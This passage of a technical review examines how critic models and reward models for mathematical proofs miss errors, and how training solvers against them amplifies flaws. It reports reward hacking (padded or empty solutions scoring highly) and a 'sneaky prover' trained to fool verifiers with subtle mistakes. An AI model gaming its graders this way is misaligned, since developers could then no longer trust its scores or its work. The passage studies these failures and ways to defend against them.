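The least realistic assumption is that miss rates stay fixed. The miscalculations that get through the first round tend to be the ones that are harder to catch, so the critic will probably miss more than 5 percent of miscalculations in the second round. The shift towards unproved claims may then be slower than in the table. Miss rates can also rise as the solver gets better, since critics tend to accept more wrong solutions from stronger solvers. A real solver also may not copy the accepted mix of errors, because it may stop making some of them or start making new ones.

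*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether the product $p_i m_i$ predicts which flaw training will amplify first. The critics compared answers with a reference instead of judging steps. In the 12 main runs where a flaw took hold, the first flaw to do so always had the highest product, but it had the highest miss rate in only six of them. In some runs, a flaw with a higher miss rate took hold later, as the formula would suggest.

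The researchers had to plant the flaws in the solver before training, because it otherwise produced them too rarely for training to amplify them. Even then, the flaws became established only on hard problems. When a solver rarely succeeds, a flawed attempt that the critic accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

### Choosing a solution or training on the score

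Picking the solution that the critic scores highest does not change the solver. If the solver makes a particular error once in 10,000 attempts, that error will appear among 16 attempts only about 0.16 percent of the time, even if the critic gives it a perfect score. Training the solver on the critic's scores can make the same error common, because each reward makes the solver more likely to repeat it.

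In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods at OpenAI, using models that are now obsolete. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model's answers to general instructions to score well on the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the true one, rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

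Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's. The true score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond the peak, more optimization makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores.

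Training moved much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so $d$ is a poor basis for comparing them. At equal imitation scores, the two looked much more alike, and training reached a slightly higher peak. Best-of-$n$ is therefore not inherently safer for a given gain in score. It is limited mainly by the number of candidates, since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, from about 1.8 for 16 candidates to about 10 for 60,000.

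*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the law. With $M$ human-style comparisons and a divergence of $K$, performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimization stops helping, and raising that limit by a fixed amount requires multiplying the data. Both laws describe an overall score, so neither shows which kinds of error increase.

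In the selection example, the share of flawed solutions can only fall, because the critic accepts sound ones more often. Training can still make a solver worse, because it can increase the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analysed this mathematically for a critic that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. If the critic accepts a share $p$ of all solutions, and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of correct solutions is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 50 to 60 percent and $q$ from 10 to 30 percent, the reward goes up, but the share of correct solutions falls from 45 to 42 percent.

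The share $q$ can rise because training changes parameters that affect all solutions, so rewarding correct ones can also make some accepted errors more likely. As those errors become more common, they contribute more to the reward, which can speed up their growth. This growth depends on the solver at that point in training, so it can also slow down or reverse.

### What solvers trained on PRM scores drifted towards

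Early accounts of training on PRM scores mostly describe crude failures. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5B model on competition problems, rewarding both right answers and high PRM scores. The model gradually began writing long strings of short steps that added nothing, and it did worse than a model rewarded only for right answers.

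This happened partly because training summed the step scores. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution earns 9 and a twenty-step one earns 18. The researchers tried two remedies, and both made training more stable. One capped each step's reward at zero, which left only penalties for bad steps. The other rewarded the difference between neighbouring scores, so most of the terms cancelled in the sum.

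In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before training. When they valued each solution by the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th the average had dropped to about 30 percent. They instead used the lowest step score as the solution's value, which extra steps could not raise.

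With the lowest score, training was stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3 percent. But around step 270, the PRM's scores rose while the number of right answers fell sharply, as eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3 percent comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect this decline.

Across their experiments, Cheng and colleagues saw solvers discuss a problem without solving it, put a whole solution into one step, or give empty and irrelevant answers. They traced the discussion without a solution to summing the step scores, and the single-step solutions to a training formula that penalised solutions with more steps. Empty and irrelevant answers were harder to prevent because a process reward model that reads only the text up to the current step cannot detect that nothing useful will follow.

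Tiwari and colleagues likewise saw PRM rewards climb above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent, but their solver was a small model that could solve almost none of the problems at the start.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek did not use PRMs to train the model. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to label reliably at scale. Training on a PRM's scores also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the solver earns high scores without doing the task well. Retraining the PRM takes extra computation. The company found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions, where the solver cannot adapt to the scores.

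A human reader would notice these failures at once, but many of the outputs contain no false step. A critic that only checks whether each step is valid has nothing to reject in a solution that makes no claims, so its miss rate for this failure is close to 100 percent. According to the selection formula, such a failure can become the most common one even if it starts out very rare. The accounts don't show whether solvers that still attempt the problem shift from miscalculations towards unproved claims.

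### Has anyone measured the shift?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how the types of error in mathematical solutions change as a solver trains against a step-level critic. Mang and colleagues come close by counting flaws after rubric training, but their counts leave out the flawed solutions that received full marks, the ones that would show which errors the critic missed.

The closest direct measurement comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model at Scale AI to satisfy lists of criteria. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B acted as the critic, deciding which criteria each answer met. The team counted a criterion as wrongly credited if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all judged that the answer didn't meet it.

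With the weaker critic, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger critic, that share showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

The critic wrongly gave credit 53,447 times, and GPT-5.4 helped sort all of these errors by type. In 36.0 percent, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6 percent, the critic treated the answer as stating something it hadn't, much as critics of proofs sometimes fill a gap themselves. In the remaining 29.4 percent, the critic accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or the right general topic.

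These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both critics, although the weaker critic gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produced more of the same failures instead of new kinds.

This is evidence against a large shift, at least in their setting. It is consistent with the formula, which predicts no change in the mix if the critic misses every type equally often. The three categories may have similar miss rates because they are so broad, and each could still contain a shift from easier to harder cases. In mathematics, where critics seem to catch false statements more reliably than missing support, the miss rates may differ more. To test this, experts would need to label the accepted errors at several points in training, using a fixed list of types and without seeing the critic's verdicts.

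### Improving the critic along with the solver

The usual reply is that developers can retrain the critic on the errors it has been accepting, which should lower its miss rates for those errors before the errors become dominant.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models and grade-school problems. In each round, they trained a small critic, the verifier, to predict whether solutions had the right answer. They then trained a much larger solver, the prover, in two roles. They rewarded it for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided the answers were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. They trained the next verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds.

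Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to succeed. Larger verifiers held up better. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several rounds. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can anticipate the mistakes of a very similar model, though their settings may also have been poor for that case.

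The sneaky prover's remaining errors became subtler. Its early wrong solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to be sound apart from one small part. People given 45 seconds per solution also became worse at spotting the errors, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. These results are consistent with the idea that selection leaves errors that are harder to detect. But this prover was rewarded for being wrong, so its behavior is weak evidence of how errors change in ordinary training.

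The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. They were still less accurate than those of a solver trained only on right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid it by training the solver for correctness first, then training a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check.

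Kirchner and colleagues' method also needs problems with known answers. It labels solutions by those answers alone, so training does not teach the verifier to reject a correct answer with flawed reasoning. This weakness would matter more on harder problems.

### Alternating between proofs and critiques

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so the critic needs another source of labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first trained a critic to predict expert grades of 0, 0.5 or 1 for proofs of competition problems. It then trained a solver on the critic's grades, used the solver's new proofs to improve the critic, and repeated the cycle. The solver also had to grade its own proofs. Its reward was based 76 percent on proof quality and 24 percent on the quality of this self-assessment, so admitting a flaw earned more than denying it.

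As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling. The critic analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the errors it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no analysis found a real error, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two cycles, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed they agreed well with expert judgment.

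For the hardest problems, the final model revised a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses or the model had completed 16 rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it earned 73.8 percent of the points.

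This is good evidence that a solver can train heavily against a critic and still produce proofs that experts accept. The early failures with PRMs are therefore not inevitable for every kind of critic. But the three competitions have only 24 problems in total, and Shao and colleagues don't report which errors the critic missed in each cycle. They also used their own critic to grade some of the other comparisons, so errors it misses would not show up in those grades.

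The automatic labels have a similar weakness. Repeating the analysis doesn't catch a kind of error that the critic never detects. A proof with such an error gets the label "correct", and the next critic learns to accept that error.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They consider two cases with the same solutions and the same verdicts from the critic, where every accepted solution is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. The training records are identical, so no method that relies on them alone can tell the cases apart. A second critic or a human reader can bring in mathematical knowledge that the first critic lacks, and the theorem doesn't rule out useful warning signs. Mahmoud and colleagues found one by comparing how probable the solver's answers were with and without the criteria in its prompt. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 training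 steps of the point where the three stronger models rated the answers highest, so developers could have used it to decide roughly when to stop.

A more direct remedy is to check some of the accepted solutions independently. When Moya and colleagues added such audits to the training of a language model, accepted errors fell and correct answers increased. Supplying known answers to even a small share of the problems can also help. When Cheng and colleagues did this for a tenth of the problems in training, the average benchmark score rose from 49.3 to 53.3 percent. Known answers can stop a solver from drifting into irrelevant text, but catching an unproved claim in a solution with the right answer requires auditing the reasoning.

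## Which changes help a critic catch more, and at what cost?

People can find errors that a critic would never flag, but they are too slow to check much text, so developers also try to improve the critic. Some changes target one kind of error. For example, the critic can list the cases before reading a proof, list each step's premises, or run code to check a sum. Other changes should help with errors of every kind. The critic can think for longer, answer a different question, read a rewritten proof, or train on better examples.

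A good change helps a critic catch more flawed steps without rejecting many more valid ones or needing too many model calls. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit et al.) scores critics by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flawed steps caught and the share of valid steps accepted. That score can rise when a critic merely becomes stricter, so it helps to work out both rates.

### More time or more votes

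Pandit and colleagues ran three models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score improved by 12.3 percent, which implies a rise from about 76 to 86.

Most of the gain from higher effort probably came from catching more errors. If gpt-oss-120B accepted about as many valid steps at low effort as at high effort, its low-effort score of 61.5 implies a catch rate of about 46 percent, compared with 61.7 percent at high effort. The drawback is that the model writes more text before each verdict.

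Voting helped much less. Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 quick, low-effort judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, then took majority votes over 4 to 16 of them. The score barely changed and stayed well below the same model's score with one slow judgment. The researchers suggest that checking steps is sequential, so several rushed attempts can't replace a careful one.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps with errors the critic usually catches and hurts with those it usually misses, and the two effects can cancel. If a critic flags a flawed step in 30 percent of its runs, a majority vote over 15 independent runs will flag that step only 5 percent of the time. If it flags a step in 70 percent of its runs, the vote will flag that step 95 percent of the time.

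Letting a single objection decide would catch far more of the errors the critic usually misses, but it would also cause the false alarms described earlier.

Majority voting helps even less when the runs are nearly identical. In the Trojan-Bench tests by Ospanov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's 16 gradings agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 proofs. The majority grade matched the experts' grade exactly on 34 percent of the proofs, compared with 36 percent for a single grading.

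### Asking about every step

A critic can be asked directly for the first error, or it can judge every step and take the first one it marks wrong. When Pandit and colleagues switched 23 critics from the direct request to judging every step, 12 scores rose and 11 fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The team hypothesizes that the switch forces a closer look at each step, which helps only critics that can judge steps well.

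The published scores allow a check of this idea. If $m$ is the plain average of two rates and $h$ is their harmonic mean, the rates are

$$m \pm \sqrt{m(m-h)}$$

On this task, the two rates are the share of sound solutions that the critic accepts and the share of flawed solutions in which it correctly identifies the faulty step. The formula doesn't show which rate is which, but the critics' other scores make that clear.

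| Critic | Request | Sound solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First error | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every step | 81% | 51% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | First error | 88% | 30% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Every step | 98% | 20% |

Gemini located no more errors than before, and its whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. Seed-OSS-36B also raised fewer false alarms, but it had raised few to begin with, and it missed more errors than before. The score of gpt-oss-20B rose the most, by 12.5 points, again mainly because it accepted more sound solutions (about 90 percent, up from at most 52 percent). Perhaps some models treat a request for the first error as evidence that there is one.

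The second request takes no extra calls, so trying it adds little compute. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both on each critic. That seems right, because the better choice also depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm.

### Many prompts instead of one

The 12 instructions that Naik and colleagues developed to find errors in olympiad proofs were too strict to use alone. Two of them, one for a strict grader and one for testing stated lemmas, gave different verdicts on 51 percent of the problems. The team therefore had Claude Code run a second search, this time for a combination of prompts that would also accept sound proofs.

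The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls per proof. Five use the same general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts for tasks such as checking each step, checking how the proof uses theorems, and arguing against the proof. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so a proof can pass even if up to four calls reject it.

On ProofBench, a set of olympiad proofs with expert grades, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones) from 75.5 percent with its best single prompt to 85.2 percent. With the ensemble, Qwen3.5-35B scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ensemble reduced both misses and false alarms, and it helped all four open models, although the search had used only one of them, GPT-OSS-120B.

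Verdicts also became more repeatable. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in all three trials on 92.0 percent of the proofs, up from 76.8 percent. Any vote would produce some of that improvement, since a total over 12 calls varies less than a single call.

This is better than the result for plain voting, probably because different prompts lead the model to make different mistakes. The theorem prompt should help with unmet conditions, and the general prompt lists missing cases and unjustified leaps as reasons to reject a proof. But the results are for whole proofs, so we can't tell which kinds of error the ensemble catches more often. Twelve calls to a small model may also cost as much as one call to a better one.

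### Rewriting the proof into modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* borrows two features of Lean, explicit premises and self-contained parts, but keeps the proof in ordinary language. On *Hard2Verify*, the method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model must not repair the proof or add missing reasons.
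2. The model compares each module with the original and rewrites any that differ in substance.
3. It checks each module in a separate call. The call includes the statements of any other modules that the argument cites, and treats them as proved. The model must still check that the conditions for using them hold.
4. A final call, the calibrator, reviews all the objections. It discards those caused by the rewriting, judges the original steps again, and decides which ones are wrong.
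5. The whole process runs several times, and a step counts as flawed if any run flags it.

One tested solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem shows the benefit. The solver proved that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. Much later in the original text, it used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten version placed the first statement next to the argument that misused it, and the critic caught the error.

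The researchers compared the modular method with asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge all the steps in one call. With eight runs of each, both found around 90 percent of the flawed steps in *Hard2Verify*, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer steps per proof.

Research mathematics was harder. The team collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a known error. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40 percent of the errors, although the modular method found more of them and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. (Some of those objections may have been right, because the authors may not have listed every mistake.)

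The most detailed test used 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which expert referees had described 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the critic, one run of the modular method found 66 percent of the errors, and one run of the ordinary method found 54 percent. About 77 percent of each method's objections were correct. The difference in errors found is about three, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

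The main drawback is the extra computation. A solution in *Hard2Verify* becomes 9.9 modules on average, so eight runs need about 80 module checks, plus the rewriting, the comparisons and the calibrator. The ordinary method needs eight calls in all. Skipping the comparison with the original reduces computation by about a quarter and lowers accuracy only a little.

Rewriting the proof seems to help in itself, and the extra calls alone don't explain the gain. Judging the rewritten proof in a single call beat the ordinary method. When the researchers used a similar number of calls to judge the original steps one by one, with the full solution in view, the critic flagged errors more cautiously. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many flawed steps as the ordinary method found in one call.

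Without the calibrator's review of the objections, the method did worse than the ordinary one. The calibrator also judges the original steps again and can report additional errors, so the full method contains an ordinary critic as well as a modular one.

In principle, this format can help a critic catch several kinds of subtle error. A missing premise is easier to notice when each module lists its premises, and modules aren't allowed to cite each other in a loop. The format can't expose a loop that runs through a textbook result, as in the L'Hôpital example. Results by kind of error aren't available for any of the three tests.

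### Spelling out each step

Sun's critic expands the original steps instead of reorganising the proof. It records the outside results that each step uses, and a step can pass only if each of those results has a proof or a precise citation. A step that the critic can neither support nor refute stays open. The critic rejects the proof after five consecutive rounds without progress.

The table shows averages over three trials on the same 21 research-level proofs.

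| Critic | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 8 | 7.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, full step-level method | 10 | 8 |

Reading sentence by sentence accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the ledger and the other rules caught one more flawed proof but rejected one more valid one, so the critic judged 18 of the 21 correctly with or without them. Both whole-proof critics had also accepted that flawed proof. Sun attributes their failure to not auditing outside theorems, which is plausible, but one proof can't establish it.

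A much simpler method did better. When Sun told Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for any flaws or nontrivial gaps, it judged all 21 proofs correctly. The problems and solutions are public, and Sun suspects Gemini was trained on them. The other critics might have been too, although the researcher discarded and repeated any run whose log showed exposure to the source material.

### Training on planted errors

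All the changes so far leave the model itself unchanged. Ospanov and colleagues instead trained two open models on about 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors to match a chosen grade. They then tested the models on the 48 handmade Trojan-Bench proofs. The table gives the models' agreement with the experts' grades (kappa).

| Model | Reference and marking scheme? | Before training | After training |
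|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | No | −0.11 | 0.06 |

Training improved both models when they had a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the trained models still agreed with the experts little more than by chance. Training also corrected their average grades. With the reference, the 9B model went from giving 3.2 points too many to giving 0.3 too many. The models may have learned more about how severely to mark a departure from the reference than about how to find an error unaided. They also answered without reasoning first, which probably limited what they could find.

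Some of the training solutions came from the same six problems as the test. When the team left those solutions out, the 9B model reached 0.23 instead of 0.35, so part of the gain depended on training on the test problems.

The training also helped the 9B model with natural errors, which are a harder test for any method based on planted ones. On ProofBench, whose proofs come from models trying to solve the problems, the 9B model's agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.79 when it was given the reference and from 0.47 to 0.53 when it wasn't. The 27B model's agreement barely changed (0.80 to 0.81 with the reference, 0.49 to 0.48 without it).

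Developers can also train critics on proofs with checked labels. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled proofs at scale by combining verdicts from several language models with human audits, then trained critics on those proofs by reinforcement learning. The critics became more accurate across different styles of proof. The choice of examples matters too, as Kong and colleagues found when they added repaired proofs.

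### Defending every possible grade

A model that tends to grade generously usually starts from a high grade and finds reasons for it. MABGrader, also by Ospanov and colleagues, counters this by having the model write the best defence of each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each defence is from 1 to 5, and the method rescales that rating to between 0 and 1.

A bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing limited tries among uncertain options, chooses which defence to rate next. After rating each one once, it picks the grade $g$ with the highest value of

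$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_g$ is the average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings for that grade, $t$ counts the rounds, and $c$ controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term favours defences with few ratings. Each proof takes 24 calls in total, including the 16 ratings, compared with 16 calls for the majority vote in the table.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error, majority vote | Average error, MABGrader |
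|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

The gains are large for Gemini and Qwen but tiny for DeepSeek, whose scores were not too generous to begin with. On proofs that deserved 0, Gemini's average score fell from 2.6 points to 0.4, but it then scored some of the better proofs about a point too low.

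The bandit algorithm cuts the number of ratings from 40 to 16 but adds little accuracy. Without it, Qwen3.5-27B rated every defence five times and reached 0.56, almost the same as with it.

Some of the improvement may also come from a built-in bias toward low grades. In one example, a proof contained an indexing error that Gemini had dismissed as a typo in its ordinary gradings. The arguments for grades of 5 and 7 both got full ratings, and the method chose 5, the experts' grade, only because it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade.

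MABGrader can't replace a step-level critic for new mathematics. It grades whole proofs, and both the defences and the ratings rely on a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues say it doesn't apply without them.

### Blind spots that move

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that some remedies shift a blind spot instead of removing it. Let $C$ be the set of answers that a solution proposes, and let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ satisfies the problem. Substituting each answer into the problem can establish the first of these statements but not the second:

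$$\text{every } x \text{ in } C \text{ satisfies } P \qquad\qquad \text{every } x \text{ that satisfies } P \text{ is in } C$$

In one of Yin's examples, a system proposed $a = 2$ where the full answer was $\{0, 2\}$. Substitution confirmed the 2 but could not reveal the missing 0. Testing more sample values makes such a gap less likely but never rules it out. A program can catch the gap by solving the equation completely and comparing its set of solutions with the proposed one.

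But this assumes that somebody wrote down the right equation. Even Lean only checks a proof against the statement it is given. If a language model wrote that statement and left out a case, the proof can be correct and the original problem still unsolved. Yin concludes that completeness then depends on the statement and the division into cases.

The same can happen with modules. The incomplete proof about squares might be rewritten as one lemma for even numbers, another for numbers of the form $4k+1$, and a theorem that cites both. Both lemmas are correct, so the critic will catch the gap only if, when it reaches the theorem, it checks whether they cover every whole number.

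Moving a blind spot can still be progress if the new weak point is easier to check. A statement is much shorter than its proof, and a person can compare it with the original problem in minutes. Similarly, "Do these two lemmas cover every number?" is an easier question than "Is anything missing from this proof?" Such methods are still worth using, but the new weak point needs checking.

Splitting a problem can also create errors. Yin built a system in which a language model divided problems into parts and a program verified the results. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 every time. The program passed its tests, but the model often divided the problem wrongly, so the program checked the wrong thing.

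### Which remedies reach which errors?

The table combines the general remedies and those for particular errors from earlier sections. An empty cell means these tests did not measure the effect. The entries use different measures and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Only four cells concern a particular kind of error, and the column for circular steps is empty.

| Remedy | Unproved claims | Missing cases | Circular steps | Miscalculations | Right answer, flawed reasoning | All errors together |
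|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | | | | | | Balanced F1 up 9 to 13 points |
| Majority vote over quick judgments | | | | | | Almost no change |
| Verdict on every step | | | | | | Balanced F1 from 12 points lower to 12 higher |
| Ensemble of prompts | | | | | | Balanced accuracy up 10 points for one model |
| Pseudo-formalization | | | | | | 28% fewer false flags, similar catch rate |
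| Strict step-level method | | | | | | 10 of 10 flawed proofs caught, against 8 to 9 |
| Training on planted errors | | | | | | Kappa up 0.01 to 0.33 with a reference |
| MABGrader | | | | | | Kappa up 0.02 to 0.27 with a reference |
| Listing facts first | | 37% of omissions flagged in medical notes | | | | |
| Listing premises | | | | | | 7 to 14 points more new errors caught |
| Running code | | | | | | Score up 0.6 to 5.4 points |
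| Separate judge for each flaw | 96% accuracy | | | 71% accuracy | | |
| Critic trained on rubrics | | | | | F1 of 0.69, against 0.55 untrained | |
| Rewarding correct critiques | | | | | | Flawed proofs caught: 67% to 72% |
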